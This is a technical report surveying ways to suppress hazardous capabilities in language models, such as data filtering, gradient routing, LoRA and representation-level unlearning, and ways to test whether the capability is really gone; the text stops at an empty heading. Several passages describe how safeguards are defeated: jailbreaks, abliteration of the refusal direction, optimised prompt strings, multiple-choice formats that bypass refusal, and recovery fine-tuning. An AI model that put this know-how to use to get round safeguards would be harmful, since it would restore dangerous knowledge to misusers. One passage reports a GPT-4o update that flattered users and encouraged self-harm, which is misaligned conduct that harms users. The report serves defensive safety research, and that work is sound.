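# Suppressing dangerous capabilities in language models: data filtering, gradient routing, LoRA unlearning and representation-level methods compared

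## What capability suppression is and when it can be done

Capability suppression means making a language model much worse at one chosen thing while trying to preserve its other abilities. Developers usually do this to prevent misuse. For example, a developer may want a model that can help with an immunology course and read clinical papers but lacks the knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. This is difficult because the two bodies of knowledge overlap. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of viral vectors, which are engineered viruses that carry genes into cells. Research on them supports gene therapy, but they judge that wide public access to the details would bring little benefit and could do harm.

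The developer specifies what to suppress with two collections of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep. After good suppression, the model has a high prediction error on the forget set and a low one on the retain set. Researchers almost never run these experiments on real weapons knowledge, so they have to infer how suppression would work on it from harmless stand-ins. These include Spanish in a model that also knows English, biology as a whole in a model trained on Wikipedia, children's stories that mention trees, and the questions of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to the hazardous kind.

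### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. The weights start out random, and training then adjusts them. At each step, the training program feeds in real text and computes the loss, a measure of the model's error. For a single token, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. The loss is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred.

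The program then works out the gradient, which holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Two changes to this rule are common in this field. Reversing the sign of the step makes the model worse at predicting the text it is training on, and most early attempts to make language models forget worked this way. Setting the gradient to zero for some weights prevents the text from changing them.

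Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a non-linear function. For example, each layer has 32 heads and 2,048 MLP units in a 64-million-parameter model trained for *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The numbers these components produce while processing a text are called activations. A suppression method can target the model's stored weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next, or its activations, which are computed anew for each prompt.

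Language models are first pretrained on general text, which for large models runs to trillions of tokens, and then fine-tuned in a shorter stage. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pretraining average. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later changes.

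### Refusing, hiding and removing

A model may refuse a dangerous request because fine-tuning taught it to decline, but it still has the knowledge, and a cleverly built prompt (a jailbreak) can often bring it out. The knowledge may instead be hidden, so that the model tries to answer and gets it wrong although its weights still hold the right answer. Or the knowledge may be removed, so that the weights no longer hold it. Li and colleagues argue for going beyond refusal because a jailbreak gains little from a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must lack the internal mechanisms a task requires, rather than merely score poorly on the task.

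Several authors use "suppression" only for hiding a capability, as opposed to removing it. In this report, "capability suppression" covers both.

Hiding a capability and removing it look the same in an ordinary test, since both produce wrong answers. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort methods by which of the two their designers intended, and argue that many methods built to remove capabilities only hide them. One experiment they describe compared a model's activations on three groups of invented facts from the same source: facts it had been trained to forget, facts it was meant to keep, and facts it had never seen. If the model had really forgotten the first group, its activations on those facts should have resembled its activations on the unfamiliar ones. But the unfamiliar facts stayed close to the retained ones, while the forgotten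 facts formed a separate cluster far from both, so the model still distinguished the material it was trained to forget. When the experimenters put a question about the forgotten facts in the same prompt as an ordinary question, the model's answer to the ordinary question also got worse. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten text acts as a signal that makes the model behave as if it were ignorant.

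Jain and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain such results: fine-tuning usually leaves an ability in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it. In their clearest example, they trained a small transformer to count, among other things, how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting the *a*s and adding one, and it appears to have done so. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original skill, and a simple linear readout could still recover the count of *a*s from the activations.

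They also tested a more natural task, using models trained on short synthetic children's stories. They taught a model to write stories with plot twists, fine-tuned it to stop, then trained it on twists again to see how fast the habit returned. Because any model can learn the skill eventually, they compared it with a control model that never saw a twist in pretraining. One fine-tuning recipe brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, level with the control. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% to 56% of stories, depending on the learning rate, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps the figures were 69% to 81%, against 44%. By 3,000 steps the gap had closed. The faster relearning shows that fine-tuning had suppressed twists in the models' output without fully removing the underlying capability.

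Jain and colleagues studied small models doing artificial tasks, and they claim only that fine-tuning rarely alters an underlying ability. In some of their counting experiments, a higher learning rate did weaken the original skill. They also did not test methods designed specifically for unlearning. The study does establish a way to tell whether an ability has been hidden or removed, called recovery fine-tuning, which later work has relied on heavily. The test retrains the model and compares how quickly it regains the ability with how quickly a model that never had the ability learns it.

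### Before, during and after pretraining

A developer can intervene before, during or after pretraining. Most research uses four families of methods.

In data filtering, the developer deletes text about the target capability from the training corpus before pretraining, so the model never trains on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats.

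Gradient routing works during pretraining. The text stays in the corpus, but its label determines which parameters it can update. The unwanted capability is meant to collect in one part of the network, which the developer then sets to zero. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method, and Shilov and colleagues developed a later variant.

The other two families start from a finished model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) unlearning freezes the original weight matrices and trains small additions to them that raise the error on the forget set. Representation-level methods train the model until its activations on forget text no longer carry useful information. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes these activations towards a random vector, and circuit breaking turns them at right angles to their original direction.

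LoRA unlearning and representation-level methods overlap, because "LoRA" refers to which weights are trained and "representation-level" to what the training tries to achieve. For example, O'Brien and colleagues implement circuit breaking, a representation-level method, by training LoRA additions at six layers. Ren and colleagues point out that LoRA cannot truly erase what the base model learned, whatever loss the developer uses, because it leaves the base model frozen.

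When to intervene depends partly on who is acting, because only an organisation that pretrains its own models can filter the corpus or route gradients. Everyone else has to work with the weights they receive. Developers who intervene early must also define what they want to suppress before they see the result. Casper and colleagues note that faults in a filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, and that correcting them may mean training again from scratch. Methods for finished models cost far less, and a developer can apply them again when a new concern arises. However, O'Brien and colleagues write that these methods persistently struggle to change a model's internal knowledge deeply enough to prevent recovery, as the wrapper experiments would predict. They suggest that the field's long concentration on such methods may be one reason it has produced so few durable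 safeguards.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much durability a developer needs depends on how people will reach the model. With a hosted model, users send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the weights stay private. The developer can screen inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

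An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its developer cannot recall it after release. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing the model but could not retrieve the copies. Anyone who has the weights can turn off the accompanying filters, run the model without monitoring, and retrain it. Casper and colleagues report that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

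For a hosted model, hiding a capability may be good enough if it stays hidden under prompting and under any fine-tuning service the company sells. Suppression is also only one of several barriers there. An open-weight model has no barrier except its weights, which an attacker can change. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make that work onerous. By their account, the best tamper-resistant methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent teams attacked them. A pretraining method needs little resistance to do better than that, and one that does may still be practical to attack.

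Removing a capability has some value for hosted models too, because input filters sometimes fail. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a developer can more credibly claim a model lacks a dangerous capability if the model resists many forms of tampering. Li and colleagues propose a compromise that is possible with hosting but not with open release, in which a company serves the suppressed model to the public and keeps the unrestricted one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

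### From deleting records to deleting abilities

The field took its name and many of its methods from a different problem. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) argued for systems that could forget particular pieces of data and everything computed from them. It gave reasons of privacy, security (an attacker may have planted false examples in the training data) and convenience. For example, a colleague of Cao and Yang kept getting news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* because a friend had once searched for it on his or her laptop. Retraining without the unwanted data would always work, but it was slow. Retraining a detector of malicious JavaScript took over a day, while the paper's shortcut took less than a second.

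European data protection law made the problem urgent, because Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) gave an exact definition of unlearning. Because training involves chance, the same data can yield many different models. Unlearning a record succeeds when it produces the same probability distribution over models as training without that record would have. To meet this standard with less computation, they split the data into shards, trained a model on each and combined the models' predictions by vote. A deletion request then required retraining on only one shard. On a dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch.

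Hazardous knowledge became a main target in 2024, when Li and colleagues published WMDP together with the method now known as RMU. Earlier work had mostly erased specific samples or facts. Li and colleagues wanted to remove whole domains of expertise, which the old definition does not cover.

A developer who wants to remove a specific record from a model knows what to delete and can judge the result against a model trained without it, but there is no such list of sources for a capability. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a capability may derive from records nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set can leave out some of the text that contributed. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer can remove a given paper on virus design from a corpus, but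 "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model assembles from many documents, and no single deletion corresponds to it. Their running example is Spiderman. A developer who deletes every copyrighted image of the character may miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue as well would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to lose.

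Removing documents from what a model has learned may not remove the capability they teach. Deleting one textbook may satisfy its author but leave the model's knowledge of chemistry intact, because many other books teach the same thing. Even a model that has lost every hazardous document may work out part of their content from the harmless ones that remain. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard such reconstruction as a basic limit on unlearning as a safety measure. They consider privacy its most viable use, because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. Their objection is strongest where hazardous skill consists mainly of combining common knowledge, as it often does in computer security. It is weaker where the skill depends on precise facts that appear in few documents, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect is true of much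 specialised scientific knowledge.

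## Defining the target and testing for its absence

A phrase like "dangerous biology" is too vague to determine which texts belong in the forget set and which in the retain set, or which questions would show that the knowledge is gone. A method can look successful because its forget set was too narrow, or because a model can easily fail the test while still having the knowledge.

### Choosing what to lose and what to keep

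Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, such as what mitochondria do, which they want a model to keep. The highest is working instructions for a weapon, which nobody can safely publish as a dataset. The middle level is expert knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the most hazardous kind. They remove this middle level and test for it, and they expect the model to lose much of the most hazardous knowledge as well. For example, a model that has lost the research on making existing pathogens more transmissible should also have lost much of what it would need to help design a new one.

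Their forget set for biology contains 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including papers that experts used to write the test questions. For the retain set, they collected 66,360 papers on general biology and screened out sensitive topics by keyword. In their experiments, however, they used Wikipedia articles instead, because training on text so close to the forget set tended to reteach the model the unwanted material. The unlearned model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology, which the Wikipedia articles did little to protect.

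A forget set can also miss part of its target. O'Brien and colleagues point out that these collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, although the same knowledge may appear in lectures, news articles or exams. To train a classifier to find such text, they had a language model rewrite each forget paper in those three forms. *SHRED* (2026) tested whether the forget papers cover the WMDP questions by searching them for any long keyword from each correct answer. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything in the cybersecurity forget set and still answer many of the cybersecurity questions.

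Experimenters need a third collection of text, covering related knowledge the model should keep, to check whether suppression has spread too far. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject to keep. They measured each model's loss on medical articles, biology preprints and papers from unrelated fields, after using a language model to take misplaced documents out of each set.

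The boundary is harder to draw around a real hazard. O'Brien and colleagues tested nearby knowledge with the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They left MMLU's virology questions out of this test because they overlap with WMDP, and also out of their test of unrelated knowledge. So neither test would detect a loss of introductory virology like the one Li and colleagues observed.

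### What WMDP measures

WMDP consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Specialists wrote them from threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to complete, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The biology part covers six areas, including dual-use virology, viral vectors and the history of biological weapons. The cybersecurity part follows an attack from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. The chemistry part covers the steps from obtaining materials to deployment. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general ability.

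The first release had 4,157 questions. In April 2024 the project dropped some biology questions with too little potential for misuse and some cybersecurity questions that were too long, according to a copy of its release notes on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms. The current version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology. The model's answer is usually taken to be the letter from A to D that it gives the highest probability, so blind guessing scores 25%.

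According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning with an early version of the team's method. This is good evidence that scores on the public questions predict scores on the sensitive ones, at least when the same experts write both in the same format. It does not show that the scores predict practical ability, which O'Brien and colleagues note may also require interpreting images and using software tools. A low score is also weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it appears, because the score depends heavily on how the tester asks the questions.

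### Right answers without knowledge

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. They also found that three language models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when given the four options without the question.

They first discarded the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. This may also remove some good questions, because a model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question if it knows that only one of the four statements is true.

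Their second repair was to hide the options. They gave the model the question and computed how probable it found each answer as a continuation:

score(*answer*) = (1/*n*) · Σ log *p*(*token*)

The sum runs over the answer's *n* tokens, each predicted from the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by *n* stops short answers from scoring higher merely because they multiply fewer probabilities. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method, called cloze scoring, scores each answer without showing the model the other options. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

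They applied both repairs to their unfiltered model and to one of the filtered ones:

| Biology questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| Guessable from the options | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% |
| Remaining after the first repair | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| Cloze scoring | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% |

Under cloze scoring, the filtered model does no better than chance. It appears to have kept a good deal of the target knowledge when scored on the full test, but much of that score comes from the guessable questions.

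A low score might also reflect a lack of practice at multiple choice rather than missing knowledge, because filtering may have removed exam-style text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 further multiple-choice documents, screened for biological terms. Both models gained about two percentage points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

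### Wrong answers despite knowledge

Tests can also make the opposite error and miss knowledge that is still in the model. Proud and Fram (2026) showed this with harmless facts in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse certain geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. When asked directly, for example to name the capital of Canada, both copies refused all 159 test questions.

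Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, propose candidates such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the trained copies about each candidate ("Is Ottawa the capital of Canada? Answer Yes or No") and chose the one with the highest log *p*(Yes) − log *p*(No). When the true answer was among the candidates, this method chose it 90.8% of the time on average. The original Qwen3-8B scored 96.2%, so the training had removed very few of the facts and hidden the rest.

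However, the query would be of little use to an attacker. Over all 159 facts, including those for which the true answer was never proposed, it succeeded 83.7% of the time. A majority vote among the small model's own proposals was right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker who had the small model would have gained nothing by consulting the larger one. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while designing the experiment. The result is evidence about what the weights still contain, but it does not show how much an attacker could extract when no weaker model knows the answer.

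Proud and Fram found a similar split after RMU, one of the representation-level methods. When they edited layer 27, ranking possible completions by probability identified the true answer for only 47% to 60% of the facts. Ranking the same candidates by the probability of "Yes" identified it for every fact in all eight runs. These edits damaged other abilities beyond the limits Proud and Fram had set. Cloze scoring resembles the completion ranking, so a poor cloze result does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge either.

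A third experiment used invented facts about film directors and a defence meant to protect refusal. Refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and an attacker can remove that direction from the weights, a procedure called abliteration. The defence is designed to mislead the attacker about which direction that is. Five defended models passed the initial checks, and abliteration cut their refusal rate from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. They then produced the right director for 0% to 46.4% of 416 questions, compared with 56.5% to 61.1% for undefended models. But they ranked the right director first among four candidates 94% to 99% of the time.

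This gap between producing and recognising an answer is harder to interpret because Proud and Fram tested the two skills on different questions. They also selected only attacks that left recognition at 90% or better, and tuned them to remove refusal rather than to recover facts. The attacks themselves may have damaged the models' ability to produce answers, so the experiment does not isolate the defence's effect.

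Multiple-choice questions can also bypass a refusal. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that reduced compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, while accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model had learned to decline but still knew the answers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. When a model has to reply with a letter, it selects one in its middle layers, and the internal signal that normally precedes a refusal does not form there. When they switched off the attention heads that select the letter in one 8-billion-parameter model, the probability of the correct letter fell sharply and signs of refusal returned. Switching off random heads in the same layers had no such effect.

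Free-form answers can reveal problems that multiple-choice answers hide. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP. In one example, RMU and NPO (negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from its original answers on forget data) both changed the model's answer from the correct B to D. When the options were removed, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced a disconnected phrase. The share of free-form answers that implied the correct one was 70% for the original model, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. NPO looks best by this measure, but it also did much more harm to the model's ability to follow instructions and solve arithmetic problems in free text, so its low rate is partly due to the model no longer being able to write properly.

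Even within one format, test results depend on how the questions are worded. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on the questions used for unlearning and far lower ones on differently phrased questions about the same claims. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that required chaining several facts often recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge better than direct questions did. A tester who reuses the wording of the forget set is therefore likely to overestimate how much the model has lost.

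### Expressing suppression as lost training

Accuracy is a coarse measure for small models, which may answer hard questions no better than chance even before suppression. Loss is more sensitive, but the same rise in loss can represent very different amounts of training. A model's loss falls quickly early in training, while an equal drop near the end may take most of the training compute. Researchers therefore convert loss into the amount of ordinary training that would produce it.

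The compute ratio, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, define it, uses a baseline model of the same size trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on the target subject about 100 times during training and fit a smooth curve *L*(*s*), which gives the loss after *s* steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline had any given loss. The compute ratio divides the step count that matches the suppressed model's loss by the one that matches the baseline's final loss:

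compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(loss of suppressed model) / *L*⁻¹(final loss of baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and its loss on virology text follows *L*(*s*) = 6.32 · *s*^(−0.1), ending at 2.0. A suppressed model has a loss of 2.5 on the same text. The baseline reached 2.5 after about 10,700 steps, so the compute ratio is about 0.11. If the suppressed model's loss were 3.0, which the baseline reached after about 1,730 steps, the ratio would be about 0.017. Raising the loss from 2.5 to 3.0 thus lowers the ratio by roughly another factor of six.

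The effective compute slowdown is the inverse of this measure. It divides the baseline's compute by the compute at which the baseline would match the suppressed model's loss. In the example, it is about 9 at a loss of 2.5 and about 58 at a loss of 3.0. Rathi and Radford report slowdowns of about 30 and more than 7,000 for two forms of filtering. These figures are only loosely comparable with those of Roland and colleagues, because Rathi and Radford read theirs off a line through fully trained baselines of different sizes, while Roland and colleagues follow one size of model through its training.

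Neither number measures how much training an attacker would need to restore the missing subject. A slowdown of 7,000 means the model predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Someone who has the weights starts from a model already trained on language and much else, so they may need little further training. A high loss can also come from general damage to the model, so the ratio on the target text means little without the ratios on retained and nearby text.

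A compute ratio of zero is rarely achievable. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues with synthetic children's stories, a model that had never seen any story about deadlines still had a compute ratio of 0.65 on such stories, because it had learned most of what it needed to predict them from the other stories.

### A protocol for claiming that suppression holds

Proud and Fram state the goal as two conditions. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the suppressed ones:

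loss of retained ability from θ₀ to θ ≤ ε

max score_*f*(cast(*a*(θ))) ≤ τ, over every attack *a* within budget *B* and every question format *f*

Here *a*(θ) is the model after an attack, "cast" converts its weights to the numerical precision in which people will run it, ε is the damage the developer will accept, and τ is the highest acceptable score on the target. We take the maximum over formats and attacks because an attacker needs only one combination that works. A developer can test only some of them, so the claim covers only the formats and budgets tried. Together with a reference model, these conditions give a five-step protocol.

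1. Ask for the same knowledge in several formats and report the highest score, measured against what guessing would achieve in each. A reasonable set includes free-form answers, multiple choice without guessable questions, cloze scoring, yes-or-no questions about candidates, and questions that combine several facts. *Cascade* (2026) shows how far this can go with plain rewording: it puts each of 400 questions about invented facts in eleven ways, from a paraphrase to a partial clue, for 4,400 answers per model.

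2. Test the model in the precision in which users will run it. Rounding the weights for release can erase small changes, so the developer's working copy and the published one may behave differently.

3. State the recovery budget: which data, how many examples or tokens, and how many training steps. Roland and colleagues allow about 0.5 million tokens of text on the suppressed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues go up to 305 million, so "resists fine-tuning" means little without the figure. The budget should cover unrelated data as well, since ordinary fine-tuning can undo some methods. The tester should also confirm that the attack works on a suppression already known to be weak. Proud and Fram skipped one set of attacks because theirs failed this check. General ability needs measuring again after the attack. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), recovery fine-tuning raised one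 model's score on the forgotten subject by 17 percentage points, but its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55% at the same time. The unlearning had wrecked the model, and the fine-tuning had partly repaired it.

4. Fix the limit on damage before training starts, with separate limits for nearby and unrelated abilities. In their experiments on programming, Proud and Fram allowed the pass rate in each of two neighbouring languages to fall by less than 10 percentage points. An average over many subjects could hide a large loss in one of them.

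5. Compare the result with a model that never saw the data, before and after the same recovery training. Chance is often the wrong reference. On the 868 biology questions, the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored about 35%, so a suppressed model of the same kind that scores 25% is not necessarily more ignorant. It may be avoiding the right answers, or it may have lost the ability to answer such questions at all. Faster relearning than the reference model's would point to hidden knowledge. Pretraining a reference model is expensive, and a cheaper option is to use invented facts, some of which the experimenter never shows to the model. That tests whether a method can erase isolated facts, which may be easier than erasing a whole field of knowledge.

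## Filtering the pretraining data, by document and by token

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so developers need a program to choose what to delete, and any such program will miss some hazardous text and delete some harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues deleted whole documents related to biological threats, while Rathi and Radford deleted individual tokens about medicine, which keeps the harmless part of a document but requires a label for every token.

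### A keyword list followed by a classifier

A classifier that can identify hazardous documents takes too much compute to run on everything, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a keyword search. To build the keyword list, they ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 15,231 of the papers in the WMDP forget set for biology to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. In a second pass, they used the same model to check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that were common in ordinary biology papers, keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in forget papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, ranging from narrow ones such as "canarypox virus" to broad ones such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

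The search flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. The other documents, about 91.6% of the pretraining data, stay in the corpus without further checks. The flagged documents go to the classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. These included forget papers and the rewritten versions described earlier, general biology papers, and web pages that the keyword search had flagged and Llama had then judged.

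O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the two stages with three sentences. A sentence about the philosopher Albert Camus contains no listed term, so it stays. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens contains a listed term, but the classifier passes it. A sentence that starts to list the steps for creating a pathogen contains a listed term and is flagged by the classifier, so the filter deletes the document.

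The classifier gives each document a probability of being hazardous. It scores long documents in chunks and classifies the whole document as hazardous if any chunk scores above the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105. They therefore deleted a flagged document if the classifier gave any part of it slightly more than a 1% chance of being hazardous. In a variant with the threshold at 0.5, the two stages removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

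Building and running both filtering stages took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of the filtering compute went into generating synthetic documents to train the classifier. The total excludes the keyword search, which runs on CPUs and takes very little compute.

### Effects on biology and on everything else

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by a 50-billion-token "annealing" stage. Half the text in that stage was new web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions. When training on filtered data, they used part of the corpus twice to match the unfiltered model's token count.

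Their strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document that the keyword search flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their weak filter does the same in pretraining but runs the classifier on the annealing documents, and it removed 4.96% of those. They also trained models with the classifier applied to the pretraining documents. The table gives scores on general tests and on the WMDP biology questions under cloze scoring, where chance is 25%.

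| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology (cloze) | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

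Every filtered model scores close to chance on the cloze questions. On the 868 multiple-choice questions left after discarding the guessable ones, they score 6 to 9 points below the unfiltered model.

The general average rose in three of the four filtered models, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps. Most of the rise came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Scores there went from 47.1% to as high as 54.1%. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score also rose by 9.7 points after some extra training on multiple-choice questions, so this test responds strongly to small changes in training. On MMLU, all four filtered models scored lower, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether filtering caused this or it was chance. If filtering does reduce general ability, these tests suggest the reduction is small.

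The models were weak, which limits what the experiment can show. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. OLMo-2 7B, an open-weight model of similar size, scores 67% on the same questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to elicit the missing knowledge through the prompt. In one attack they put 16 solved questions before the real one, and in another they added a string of characters that a search program had optimised to produce correct answers. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model to which they had applied circuit breaking after training. Filtering resisted the optimised strings better on average, while circuit breaking resisted the solved examples better. Without any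 attack, circuit breaking gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores and filtering gave slightly lower cloze scores. On these tests, filtering suppresses biology knowledge about as well as a method that needs far less compute and works on a finished model. The stronger argument for filtering is that the filtered models withstood recovery fine-tuning for much longer.

### What a filter gets wrong

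A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it removes that are hazardous. On labelled test documents, the keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous, and a filter performs at those rates:

- hazardous documents removed: 0.98 × 10,000 = 9,800
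- all documents removed: 9,800 / 0.44 ≈ 22,300
- harmless documents removed: 22,300 − 9,800 = 12,500
- hazardous documents left: 10,000 − 9,800 = 200

The filter deletes more harmless documents than hazardous ones, but it removes only about 1.3% of the harmless documents. It reduces the hazardous share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.02%. The web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used has about 410 million documents, so at the same rates about 82,000 hazardous documents would remain, more than three times as many as the WMDP forget set for biology contains.

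The precision figure does not carry over to a real corpus, because it depends on how common hazardous documents are, and they made up more than a third of the test set. In the pretraining corpus, the keyword list removed 8.42% of the documents, or 84,200 in every million. If 1% of that corpus was hazardous, at most 10,000 of those 84,200 deletions were correct, so the precision was 12% or less. The true share is unknown, and O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They think the filter probably removed a great deal of harmless text.

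The examples O'Brien and colleagues printed support this. All come from documents that both the keyword search and the classifier had flagged. They include a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, and a programmer's question about how to protect compiled code from reverse engineering. The filter also removed exercises in translating into French, possibly because the classifier had been trained only on English.

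Removing such documents would hardly affect a model's score on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, or on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description. But it could leave the model ignorant of how the pandemic affected trade or sport, and none of the general tests was designed to detect that gap. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They regard the filter's poor precision as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve.

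### Adding false information

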